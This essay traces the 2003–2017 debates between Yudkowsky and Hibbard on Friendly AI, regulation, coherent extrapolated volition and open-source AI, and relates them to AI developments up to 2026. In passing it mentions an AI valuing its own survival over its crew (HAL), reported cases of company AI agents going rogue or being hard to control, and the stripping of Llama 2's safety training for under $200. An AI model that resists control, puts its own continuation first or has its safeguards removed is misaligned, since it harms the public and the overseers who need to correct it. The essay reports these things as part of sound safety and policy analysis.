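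He thought delay would make things worse. As computers get faster, building an AI takes less insight, because researchers can use brute force, for example by breeding programs through artificial evolution. But faster computers do not make it easier to work out how to make an AI safe. The best time to build a Friendly AI is therefore soon after it becomes possible, while only very able people can do it. If computing power became too plentiful, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". Outlawing the research would give the lead to fringe groups and rogue states.

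He instead recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you like and speeding up its development. Even one supporter does some good this way, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough votes. People could support Friendly AI through the institute or their own projects.

In the meantime, Yudkowsky relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the safety problem well. That is hard to reconcile with his point about brute force, because if money for computers can replace insight, the leading project may be the richest one. He recognized this and wrote that safety would then depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. The leading companies of 2026 have enormous computers but no such theory, and they only partly understand what goes on inside their models.

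### "Nothing to fight over"

Hibbard began his critique of 9 May 2003 with this part of the paper, objecting that history "vividly teaches the danger" of trusting individuals' good intentions. Yudkowsky replied that history showed the same danger in trusting the intentions and competence of governments. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem was people who would do it by accident.

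He argued that giving a machine a chosen set of values is extremely hard. People who believe that AIs just do what they are told would think the main question is who gives the orders, and they would build a machine that does something else entirely. He thought a company that tried to build a superintelligence to maximise its profits was dangerous because it would lose control of the machine, and everyone would die, including the shareholders. People who fight over the machine's values are, in his words, "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". If someone did learn how to give a machine any values they liked, they could just as well give it values that represent humanity fairly, so no one would gain by fighting in that case either.

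Yudkowsky did not want to impose his own morality either. He expected later generations to see the people of 2003 as barbarians, so he wanted an AI that could improve morally, as civilisations do. In the 2001 paper, he responded to the common worry that the singularity would benefit only the rich by arguing that this could happen only in a slow singularity without Friendly AI. After a hard takeoff, he argued, a Friendly AI with advanced nanotechnology would have no interest in anyone's money. He imagined it offering each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system.

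The argument is weakest where it moves from what a builder can do to what a builder will do, a step Yudkowsky supported with a claim about character. He found it hard to believe that anyone who mastered such a difficult art would use it for something "so small and mean". He also thought that such a person would deeply understand the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. He wrote that anyone who understood it could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. The mathematician John von Neumann is a counterexample, since he co-founded game theory, the field to which the puzzle belongs, but favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

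Hibbard had argued that the researchers would not get to decide, because wealthy organisations would buy, copy or seize their work. Yudkowsky answered that the institute was a non-profit and that he was "not for sale at any price". That was a good answer for one researcher, but he admitted that he controlled only his own choices.

### Six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics depended on six assumptions about AI, all of them wrong. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May.

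| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term", since intelligence means understanding long-term effects | Denied "short-term" and left the rest unanswered |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI | Power depends on computers and efficient algorithms, and nobody can keep essential algorithms from powerful organisations | Mostly accepted |
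| AI improves gradually everywhere, with no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses how AIs should learn and evolve | Speed left unanswered |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is easy | He never said that building safe AI was easy | Denied |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | Government workers regulate nuclear power, and AI will be unsafe unless they regulate it too, though this will not be simple | Accepted with reservations |
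| Society and the builders want different values, officials can understand the difference, and it matters more than the builders' greater competence | Machines built for profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and machines built for war may kill many people | Accepted the conflict but left the comparison with competence unanswered |

Hibbard's nuclear example supports Yudkowsky's position almost as much as his own. Engineers know what makes a reactor melt down, so inspectors know what to look for, but in 2003 nobody knew what an inspector should look for in a superintelligence. Hibbard added that Americans had decided democratically to stop building nuclear plants because they doubted the plants' safety. Cost mattered at least as much, and the decision was not clearly safe, since coal smoke has killed far more Americans than nuclear power has.

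The comparison that Hibbard skipped is a real difficulty for him. Suppose a company with the best engineers has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a public project with weaker engineers has a 40 per cent chance. Count a catastrophe as 0 and a machine that serves everyone as 1. The public project is then worth 0.6. The company's project is worth 0.8 × v, where v is the value of a future in which the machine serves only the company. The public project is the better choice only if

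0.8 × v < 0.6, which means v < 0.75.

Someone who thinks life under the company would be nearly as good as life under a fair machine should prefer the better engineers. Hibbard clearly thought it would be much worse, but he did not weigh that difference against the risk of an accident. He called a machine "unsafe" whether it enriched its owners or got out of control, which made the trade-off hard to see.

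Yudkowsky made a concession that received little attention. He was concerned with AIs that go "FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. If powerful organisations owned programs that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". AI in 2026 fits his description of these programs fairly well. Several companies have models of similar ability, more computing power generally produces better ones, and progress, though fast, has come one release at a time. But he was right that nobody can reliably give an AI whatever values they like, or tell its values from its design.

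### Undefined words

Hibbard's other main complaint was that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, which left the programmers or the AI itself to decide what they meant. A corporation could therefore follow every recommendation and take "good" to mean good for its shareholders.

Yudkowsky admitted that his theory was incomplete. A finished version would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, information that reaches the AI's sensors, and computations the AI can perform. But he rejected the idea of a loophole, because he had not written the guidelines to force anyone to do anything. He doubted that he could get even enthusiastic programmers to understand his method, and he thought it was hopeless to force it on an opponent. His answer is reasonable, since a company with bad intentions does not need a loophole in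 a voluntary document. Hibbard's criticism still matters because the institute recommended voluntary adoption as an alternative to law.

Durant Schoon, another subscriber, defended the institute on 14 May. He argued that an AI should understand why it has its values, so that it could reconstruct them if something damaged them or the world changed. He worried that a machine with fixed instructions to make people happy might flood them with microscopic robots that tamper with their brain chemistry.

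Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values. An AI needs a standard to judge one set of values better than another, and that standard is itself a value. His example was HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which valued its own life above the lives of the crew and would still have done so had it been more intelligent. The philosopher David Hume made much the same point in 1740 when he observed that facts alone do not tell anyone what they ought to do. Hibbard thought the institute was so afraid of defining the basic values wrongly that it had left them ambiguous, and that powerful people would exploit the ambiguity.

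Hibbard was right that an AI needs values to start from, but his own draft regulation had a similar gap, because it did not specify whose happiness counts. Undefined words have turned out to be more useful than he expected. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. The document uses "good" and "wise" in their everyday senses, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has a fair idea of what people mean by them. But Anthropic can still rewrite the document and retrain the model whenever it likes, so the public has as little say over what "good" means as Hibbard feared.

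### What humanity would want

A year after the exchange, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a Friendly AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He starts with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is his guess, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

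The AI would work out the volition of the whole human species. Yudkowsky described this as what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Three things make it more cautious:

- **Spread:** it cannot predict what someone would want.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict one another.
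- **Distance:** the person today would find the extrapolated wish hard to understand.

Agreement depends on how strongly people feel as well as how many of them there are. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a weighted sum shows the idea. If 60 per cent of people mildly want something, with a strength of 1, and 10 per cent strongly oppose it, with a strength of 7, the totals are 60 for and 70 against, and the AI does not act. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would shut down safely. He considered having a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted result and could only approve or reject it.

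One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's goals. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Nobody else would advise a programmer to listen to Dennis, and Dennis cannot persuade anyone with an argument that depends on his own name. Like Rawls, Yudkowsky wanted a rule that people could accept without knowing that it favoured them.

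In Yudkowsky's harder case, al-Qaeda programmers are skilful enough to build a superintelligence but afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore them if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so they would do better to tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to have the machine work out what he and everyone else would want if they were wiser. They can take the same advice themselves because they are sure that wiser people would accept Islam, while Yudkowsky is equally sure that they would not. Both sides expect the extrapolation to prove them right, so neither has a reason to fight over it.

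This argument is ingenious, but it can persuade only people who think they may be mistaken. Yudkowsky excluded every project run by someone like Dennis, and those were the projects that worried Hibbard. He wrote that he "honestly" did not know whether the cautious projects that remained would have anything to fight over, although in May 2003 he had been certain that they would not.

### Hibbard's critique of 2005

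In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, which uses an earlier name for the proposal, Hibbard (2005) thought it an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words like "good". He also found it close to his own idea of a machine that predicts what will make people happy and gives unhappiness extra weight. He thought the main difference was that he wanted people and the machine to keep influencing each other, whereas Yudkowsky would have the machine calculate a "final" answer in advance. That was not quite fair, because Yudkowsky expected the machine's first task to be finding out what rules people would prefer to his own.

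Hibbard's strongest objection was that the theory still left out politics. It could protect humanity only if the institute built the first superintelligence, and he found that hard to imagine when its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. He argued that if the institute did succeed, the government would take over the project, as it had tried to do with George Davida's encryption device. Yudkowsky had begun his essay by supposing that the institute would raise the money, solve the technical problems and finish "before anyone else". The institute never came close to building a superintelligence, while Google is now one of the leading AI companies and Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's early growth.

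He also doubted that the calculation would produce an answer. A prediction of the future is a range of possible futures, and people might want different things in each of them. LessWrong's old wiki likewise lists among the theory's main problems the possibility that human values do not converge. But Yudkowsky had planned for disagreement. In a later remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, he explained that the AI should "only act on the coherent parts" and otherwise keep people's options open. People who agree on little else would presumably still agree that they do not want to be turned into paperclips, an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*.

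Hibbard's better objection was that if people disagreed so much that the machine shut itself down, nothing would stop someone else from building a superintelligence that disregarded what people wanted. Only laws or another powerful machine could prevent that, and the institute had advised its supporters to ignore politics.

Hibbard's last objection was mathematical, and it was weak. The institute hoped to prove that an AI's main goal would stay the same however much the AI changed itself. Hibbard cited Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that people can see the truth of such statements, and that a machine based on a consistent system must therefore be less capable than a person. Hibbard inferred that an AI covered by the institute's proof would probably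 have the same limitation.

Most logicians reject Penrose's argument. A person can see that the unprovable statement is true *if* the system is consistent, but a machine using the system can prove this too. To know that the statement is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent, and people have no special way of knowing this about a complicated system. In any case, the theorem does not prevent engineers from proving particular facts about particular programs, which they do regularly. Such a proof also does not limit the program to reasoning within the system the engineers used.

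Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which creates a real problem for an AI that requires proof before it changes itself. Such an AI has trouble verifying a successor that reasons by the same rules. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on this problem in 2013.

### "Democracy has known bugs"

By late May 2003 the argument had become bitter. On 21 May Samantha Atkins, a subscriber to SL4, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Atkins called Hibbard's faith in them "touching" but undeserved. On 29 May, after Hibbard had posted his draft regulation, Yudkowsky wrote that democracy has no divine right and does not make anyone infallible. He considered Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. "Democracy has known bugs", he wrote,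 and in a singularity they would predictably kill people. He thought Hibbard's regulation had just demonstrated one of them.

Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had also said that if he were in the habit of proposing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would certainly ensure safety, by "eliminating intelligence".

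In a note below his original critique, Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for democracy "based on contempt for the general public". This attitude reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to act for humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery once they get power.

The charge is fair to Atkins's message, although she was not writing on the institute's behalf. Voters do not need algebra to know whether they want a machine that serves everyone or one that serves its owners, just as they do not need chemistry to want safe medicines. The charge is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, who distrusted the public's judgement but cared about its interests and wanted his AI to take account of every living person, including terrorists. Hibbard would reply that people are entitled to a say as well as to good treatment. Yudkowsky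 did expect people to vote directly on their future eventually, but only once they were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. He also thought a Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that would stop anyone from harming anyone else. A small private group that hopes to start such a machine should expect people to question its authority to do so.

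Yudkowsky was right, however, about the regulation itself. He had warned in 2001 that officials would choose a plausible theory and enforce it, and that this would harm further progress. The draft would have made Hibbard's own design for recognising happiness compulsory, nine years before Hibbard admitted that it had a serious error.

Yudkowsky's theories changed just as quickly. He declared part of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* obsolete within two days of writing it, and thought he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. Such rapid changes are a good reason for legislators not to require anyone's design, and an equally good reason not to let one small group launch a superintelligence without outside review.

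### What they really disagreed about

Much of the disagreement depended on how hard it is to give a machine values. Yudkowsky is right that nobody should want to build a selfish superintelligence if the problem is so hard that every attempt kills the owners. But if owners can get a machine to obey without first solving the problem of human morality, they will compete to do so, as Hibbard argued. Arbital describes Coherent Extrapolated Volition as something to try only if you are "extremely confident" that you can align an AI with complicated goals. Builders will presumably manage simpler goals first, and an obvious one is to do what the operator says. Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 that an immature Friendly AI "might as well do what the programmer says", perhaps with a veto of its own. That would give the programmer's employer a great deal of power worth fighting over.

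So far the truth lies between the two views. AI models obey their owners well enough to make the owners rich, but not reliably. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about governments, though Yudkowsky has changed his mind on this more than Hibbard did. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought it practically impossible to stop AI by law, and suggested that anyone who disagreed should first get every country to give up nuclear weapons. Since 2024 his institute has campaigned for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This is consistent with his old view that officials cannot recognise a safe design, since they would not need to recognise one to enforce a halt. But a halt would require governments to cooperate far more closely than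 Hibbard's licences would have.

Goertzel thought the most important disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hibbard was over the speed of takeoff, and their own statements support him. Yudkowsky was prepared to leave slow-moving AI to ordinary politics. Hibbard accepted on 26 May that if the singularity came too fast for the public to act, there was no point in worrying about regulation, "because it will be too late". So each partly agreed with the other about what to do if takeoff came at the speed the other expected. By 2006 Yudkowsky had also accepted that legislation could help if no single AI could do catastrophic damage and most AIs were friendly.

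Goertzel moved further from the institute in October 2010, when he complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had never seen a clear argument for the institute's claim that advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless someone had designed it to be provably safe. He had to construct the argument himself, and one of its premises was a hard takeoff.

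Even a slow takeoff can end with a machine that nobody controls. In a fast one, who owns the first machine matters more, because nobody else will have time to catch up.

### How much time has the public had?

Hibbard predicted in 2003 that when machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, many would be frightened and politicians would get excited. He thought science fiction had prepared people for this, and that they would no more allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. A company might hide the first intelligent machines, he thought, but not for long in an open society with plenty of whistleblowers.

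The surprise came in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public has since had four years to react, which is long enough for elections, summits and several laws. Hibbard was right about the time available but too optimistic about how people would use it. A recent American poll found that most adults think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, October 2026), yet the United States still has nothing for AI like its system for licensing nuclear reactors. But the whistleblowers he predicted have appeared. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests.

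None of this rules out a hard takeoff, because that would begin later. *Milestones for GISAI*, a 2001 message to the SL4 list, defined a hard takeoff as the point at which an AI starts to improve itself without significant further human help and does not stop until it has passed human intelligence. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* applies the term to anything from minutes to months. AI has not reached that point, but it is doing more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

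Lawmakers may therefore have less time for the next stage than they had for the last. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of task AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. For the best public models it is now up to 27 hours of a skilled person's work. California needed about 23 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047, the bill its governor vetoed, to the day SB 53 took effect. If the trend continued for another 23 months, the length of task would grow by a factor of

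2^(23 / 3.6) ≈ 84,

from 27 hours to about 2,270, which is more than a year of full-time work.

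## Would publishing AI designs protect the public?

Publishing the design of a superintelligence would help outsiders find mistakes and dishonesty in it, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build a dangerous one. Hibbard argued in 2008 that the benefits outweighed the risks. His argument is strong for publishing what an AI is for and how its owners trained and instructed it, but much weaker for giving away the AI itself. He later put more emphasis on disclosing an AI's purpose, though he still wanted the code published.

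### Agents for everyone

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard started from the division of labour. People specialise, so they rely on experts to act as their agents. Politicians make laws for voters, and executives run companies for shareholders. Agents may be tempted to serve their own interests, so the people they represent need to see what their agents decide and stand to gain.

Hibbard then argued that the people who design superintelligence, and those who control the money and computers for it, are agents for all humanity "whether they like it or not", because their work will change everyone's life. With so much at stake, he expected them to face intense temptation. He wanted the law and public opinion to recognise them as agents. That would require transparency, including an open-source design, which anyone may read, use and change.

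However, a company can affect people without being their agent. A factory's manager does not work for its neighbours, for example, and the law protects them from the smoke without giving them the factory's plans. Hibbard admitted that no law yet treated AI designers as humanity's agents, so he was proposing a new duty, which is reasonable for a technology that nobody can opt out of. But disclosure restrains an agent only if the people he represents can act on what they learn. Shareholders can vote out a director if they learn that he has cheated them, but citizens would have no vote on what a company's AI does, even if they could read all of its code.

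### Many readers

Hibbard also wanted as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for errors. Suppose any one expert has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a certain flaw. Five reviewers inside a company have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it between them, while 500 outside readers have a chance of

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99 per cent.

This assumes readers will read the code and won't all miss the same flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the web's traffic, was in public code for two years before anyone reported it in April 2014. On the other hand, in March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. Open code made it much easier for him to trace the delay to a back door that someone had planted in a compression tool used throughout Linux.

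Reading the code reveals less about a modern AI model, because its behaviour comes mostly from billions of trained numbers. Outsiders who have those numbers can still run experiments on the model. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, suggested that such outside help might improve safety more than performance. Developers find out quickly whether their AI works, but they get much less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

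### Can anyone prove that an AI will stay friendly?

Hibbard thought that having many people read AI designs was the best protection available, because nobody could guarantee safety in advance. In September 2006 Shane Legg, a doctoral student who later co-founded DeepMind, argued on his blog that it was impossible to prove an AI would stay friendly, as the Singularity Institute hoped to do. Yudkowsky debated this with him. As Hibbard summarised the debate, Legg showed that no one can establish in advance how much power an AI will have over physical events. Yudkowsky's answer was that he needed a proof only about the AI's intentions, which had to remain friendly.

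Hibbard sided with Legg. An AI's intentions exist in a physical machine, so a proof that they will never change must also prove that the AI can keep part of the physical world, its own hardware, in a certain state. If Legg was right, nobody can prove that either.

The inference fails because Yudkowsky was looking for a conditional proof. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) had already made the assurance depend on the starting code and on chips that behave as their designer specified. A cosmic ray that changes a number in memory does not refute such a proof, since the proof never covered faulty chips. Engineers can also make faults very rare. If one computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, three independent computers that vote on each result can reach a wrong majority only if at least two fail, which has a chance of about 3 in a million.

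Legg's argument was also less solid than Hibbard believed. Although sceptical about such proofs, Nintil's blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* reports that Legg's sketch did not hold up. A reader's comment below the post suggests that even if it is impossible to prove that an AI is powerful and safe, because that includes proving that it is powerful, someone might still prove that *if* it is powerful, it is safe.

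A similar argument, which attracted press attention in 2021, starts from the fact that no general test can tell whether any given program will ever stop. If someone had a general test for safety, they could take any program and add a harmful instruction that runs only after the program finishes. The new program would be unsafe exactly when the old one stops, so the safety test would also reveal which programs stop, which is impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, pointed out that this rules out only a test that works on every program. Designers need to check only one program, and they can write it to be easy to check.

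Hibbard's practical advice still holds, even though his argument for it fails. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel distinguished an AI that is friendly "internally" from one that is friendly "physically". His extreme example was a perfectly well-meaning AI on a planet watched by aliens who destroy any world that produces a mind with an IQ over 1,000. He guessed that a self-improving AI could provably keep its goals if a separate component, like a nagging parent, continued to judge its plans. But the proof would have to assume that this component judged correctly and that nobody tampered with the hardware. Outside readers could question both assumptions, and Hibbard added that they would also find errors in the proof. Software can now do much of the proof-checking, but people still have to decide whether the theorem describes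 the right machine.

### Lessons from a weather program

Hibbard also expected openness to make the politics of AI less hostile, because people would know that they and experts they trusted had a part in the decisions. He based this on his experience with software. He had worried about releasing the code of his program Vis5D, but none of his fears came true. Users often surprised him with their generosity, and the mailing lists for his programs had some foolishness but no flame wars. By contrast, a proprietary system in his department led to mistrust and technical trouble. He called this evidence anecdotal, but it changed his general political views.

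Vis5D's openness is weak evidence about superintelligence. Its users were mostly scientists who wanted the same thing, and none of them could use a weather display to dominate the others. The SL4 mailing list was also open, but Hibbard's arguments there became bitter because they were about who would control the world.

### Help for the wrong people

The main objection to open-source AI is that malicious and careless people can use it. Hibbard raised this objection himself in 2008 and answered that competent, well-meaning builders would stay ahead and that their AIs would stop the dangerous ones. As in 2003, he expected democracies to win the race and progress to be gradual enough for voters to demand action.

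But a careless builder can do terrible damage without winning the race. Bostrom gives the example of a microbe that is cheap to engineer but far too expensive to protect against. Publication would also undermine Hibbard's own 2003 plan for catching outlaws. The plan relied on outlaws needing many experts, some of whom would talk to the police, but an outlaw with a finished design needs fewer.

Bostrom's larger worry was that openness would make the race closer. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of an AI is ready. A company with a two-year lead can wait and still be ahead, but if everyone has the same code, a less careful developer may overtake one that pauses. Bostrom accepted that a closer race makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI, which Hibbard wanted to prevent.

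Who benefits from openness depends on which resources are scarce. Bostrom sketched a model in which building an AI requires several key ideas. Suppose there are five, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in a given period. A team of ten then has a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, of finding each. If everyone works in secret, the team is 6.5^5, or roughly 12,000, times as likely as the individual to find all five. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the team is 6.5 times as likely to find it.

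Publishing AI designs helps small groups while ideas are scarce. Once everyone has the ideas, whoever has the most computers has the advantage. Hibbard had argued since 2003 that this would be rich companies and governments, so open code could strengthen the organisations he wanted to restrain.

Hibbard returned to the objection in March 2016, after he, Goertzel and three others had published an article and a petition for transparent AI. Critics cited *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), in which Alexander imagined a group in the 1920s that was so afraid of one country monopolising the atomic bomb that it sent every household instructions for making one at home. Alexander worried about what "Dr. Evil" and "Dr. Amoral" would do with technology that "Dr. Good" had published. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) asked how anyone would know that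 Dr. Good was good. He thought governments could find Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral, because the first human-level AIs would need enormous computers and would have to interact with the world to learn.

By November Hibbard was calling the objection "valid" and wanted governments to search for powerful AI systems as they search for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such searches could work against someone training a new AI in a huge data centre, but they would be much less effective against someone who downloads a finished one, because running a copy takes far less equipment.

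Hibbard (2017) also argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that publication gives criminals little advantage, since better algorithms keep a competitor ahead for only a year or so. If that is true, publishing algorithms also gives ordinary people little power, and mainly lets them know what the powerful are doing.

### The comparison with weapons

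In 2008 Hibbard accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought AI was different. An elite has good reason not to use those weapons, because it would destroy things it could have profited from and lose its legitimacy. If it uses AI selfishly, it becomes more powerful without destroying anything, and it can use AI to stop others from developing their own.

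This is a good argument against trusting the people who hold the secret, although he underestimated what they gain from weapons. A government can benefit from a bomb for decades by threatening to use it. But the usual reason for secrecy is to keep the weapon from everybody else, and his argument does not cover that reason. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, partly because it released a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. It killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Better instructions might have made the cult far deadlier, and a sufficiently capable AI could supply them, so the design of such an AI is partly a weapons secret too.

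In *We Need AI Transparency*, Hibbard (2019) used the comparison with biological weapons that he had earlier rejected, calling the treaties on those weapons a good model for treaties on AI. He allowed that national security might require some secrecy, but never for a system that deals with the public.

### Code, purpose and the power to decide

Hibbard (2016) asked supporters to publicize the petition in *Getting the word out about the petition*. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna replied the same day that the petition combined two different things. She thought it was very important to know what AI is used for and how it works, but dangerous to give away advanced AI, because the code might have bugs that harm ordinary users or lack safeguards against bad actors.

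Hibbard's 2008 paper had also treated informing the public as nearly the same as giving it control. A company's AI companion might talk to millions of lonely people and, for a fee, steer them towards a political candidate. If the company published the code and trained weights, criminals could run copies, but an expert might study them for months without noticing the steering. If it published the system's purpose and methods, including who pays, what the training rewarded and what standing instructions the companion follows, everyone would know at once. The company could still keep steering users until voters got a law passed against it.

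Hibbard moved towards the second kind of disclosure after his 2014 book. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), he accepted that competing companies have valid reasons for secrecy and asked for these to be balanced against the public interest. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2016), the article behind the petition, argued that people can resist persuasion once they can see it. It also favoured open code, partly because people in poor countries could adapt it without waiting for a corporation to find it profitable to serve them.

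In February 2017 Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a conference of AI researchers. Only two dealt with transparency, one about the causes of harm and one about decisions in court. Others called for AI to follow human values, but people disagree about values, and he did not want the public to have to trust a technical elite to settle the conflicts.

Hibbard was still calling for disclosure in 2020, when he proposed that everyone should have access to the source code and design documents of any system that affects them, except military systems that exchange information only with uniformed personnel. In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), which two newspapers rejected, he added a penalty. Any AI that talks to the public online would lose its internet access unless its code, design documents, training procedures, goals and instructions were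 public. One country could enforce this within its borders, much as China blocks websites.

Hibbard's favourite example was Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Trade secrecy protected the software, but researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing any code. The case supports independent testing at least as well as it supports publishing designs.

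Hibbard did not trust private auditors to examine AI in confidence, because the secrets would be too valuable. The Enron case supports his concern. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. But an inspector on a public salary could examine a model and publish the findings, which would give people most of the knowledge they need without giving criminals the model. Hibbard's 2003 licensing scheme relied on inspectors.

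Publishing a chatbot's instructions has already proved useful. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and started publishing them. Anyone could then read what xAI said it was telling Grok to do, without needing the model itself.

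### Open models and disclosure laws

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. Most companies that release such models keep their training data secret, so the public can use the models but learns little about how they were made, which is nearly the opposite of disclosing purpose and methods. A few projects, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, also publish their data and training code.

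Open models have increased competition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming, and a week later the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. The best open models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so no company can charge whatever it likes for ordinary AI, although the leading companies still have the strongest models and the largest computers.

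Openness has not produced the cooperative politics that Hibbard hoped for. In June 2025 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Openness has not kept developers independent either. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), Goertzel addressed the worry that big companies would buy every promising project. He replied that some people, such as those behind OpenAI, were already too rich to be bought, but in 2019 OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft.

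Misuse is harder to stop when a model is open. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. That year the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one forum for child abusers in one month, and reported that offenders mostly used open image models. Criminals and spies also use closed models, but the owner can cut off their access, which isn't possible once someone has downloaded an open model. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and closed the group's accounts.

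Developers can make open models safer before they release them. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model trained without texts on dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the subject. The method does not help if someone gives the model the information while using it. It suits skills that only a few texts teach, but a developer could hardly remove everything useful for fraud or hacking and still have a good general model.

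Lawmakers have mostly required developers to disclose information about their models, not to publish the designs. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation for regulators. It exempts all but the most powerful open-source models from the documentation requirement. California's SB 53 comes closer to Hibbard's interest in purpose, because large developers must state the intended uses of each new frontier model, but a company can satisfy that with a phrase like "general assistance". The law also lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish.

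## Is the political problem harder than the technical one?

Hibbard always thought the political problem was harder, but the answer depends on how reliably the owners of a powerful machine can control it. If they can control it, the main danger is what they will do with it; otherwise, their intentions hardly matter. Hibbard debated the question from April to July 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. Muehlhauser took the political danger much more seriously than Yudkowsky had in 2003, but he thought Hibbard had no solution to the technical problem. Reports from 2026 support Muehlhauser's view that the technical problem was unsolved. They also suggest that competition between companies, which Hibbard counted as politics, is making it worse.

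### Two kinds of risk

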